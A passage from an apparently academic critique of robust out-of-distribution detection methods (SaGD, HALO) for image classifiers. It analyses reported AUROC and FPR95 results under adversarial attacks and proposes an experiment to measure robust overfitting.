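| None | 30.32% | 22.46% | 0.949 | 0.958 |
| PGD | 30.87% | 28.69% | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Jitter | 31.97% | 26.43% | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| FAB | 31.49% | 28.99% | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| FGSM | 38.08% | 37.19% | 0.933 | 0.930 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 31.39% | 22.32% | 0.947 | 0.958 |

These gains are not evidence that SaGD reduces robust overfitting. FPR95 improved by 7.9 points on clean images but by an average of only 4.0 points under the five attacks. If the step mainly prevented a loss of robustness, the gain should be larger under attack. Li and colleagues trained for 500 epochs, long enough to look for a decline, but they don't report AUROC by epoch or compare results on training and test images. The step helped only when combined with adversarial training. Without adversarial training, it raised FPR95 from 69.08% to 73.35%. That fits their explanation that adversarial training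 makes the loss sharper, but better convergence could produce the same gains without changing overfitting.

The attacks may not have targeted the detector either. Li and colleagues don't say that they attacked the nearest-neighbour score, and an effective attack on that score would lower AUROC. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, for example, SaGD's AUROC rose from 0.873 on clean images to 0.881 under PGD.

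A version trained on FGSM attacks improved even more under attack. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.522 on clean images, 0.912 under FGSM and 0.855 under PGD. Catastrophic overfitting would have made AUROC collapse under PGD, so it doesn't explain this result. The network may instead have fit attacked in-distribution images so closely that it scored clean ones more like outliers. Li and colleagues conclude that a network can fit a particular type of attack, but their tests don't show how such a network would respond to an attack on its detector.

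### An experiment that could measure overfitting

An experiment could train HALO on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the TIN597 images as outliers and keep the rest for testing. Training would run for 200 epochs, with a checkpoint saved every five epochs and no selection of the best one. A control run would use the same outliers without attacking them. Two-sided attacks at 8/255 would then target each checkpoint's detection score.

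| Possible overfitting | What to measure under attack | Result that would indicate it |
|---|---|---|
| Decline over epochs | AUROC on training images and on held-out ID and TIN597 images | AUROC falls on held-out images while it rises on training images |
| Fit to the training outliers | AUROC on training outliers, held-out TIN597 images and other OOD datasets | AUROC is much higher on the training outliers than on the others |
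| Fit to the attacked score | AUROC with softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, each attacked directly | Attacking the outliers in training helps the softmax score but not the others |

Testing the detector on training ID images with held-out outliers, and on held-out ID images with training outliers, would show which kind of image it had overfitted. Better detection of the training outliers than of held-out TIN597 images would suggest that the detector had memorised the training outliers. A further drop from TIN597 to other datasets could come from overfitting or from those datasets being harder. Subtracting the same drop in the control version would remove much of the difference in difficulty.

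The attacks should include one-step PGD to detect catastrophic overfitting. They should also include a gradient-free method, because vanishing gradients could make a late checkpoint look more robust than it is. The highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to chance, so the experimenters should choose the best epoch on one half of the held-out images and measure the decline on the other half.

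Five runs of each version would show whether a decline exceeds normal variation. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO for 50 epochs in about 75 minutes on one H100 graphics processor. At that rate, all ten runs would take about 50 hours, not including the attacks on the saved checkpoints.
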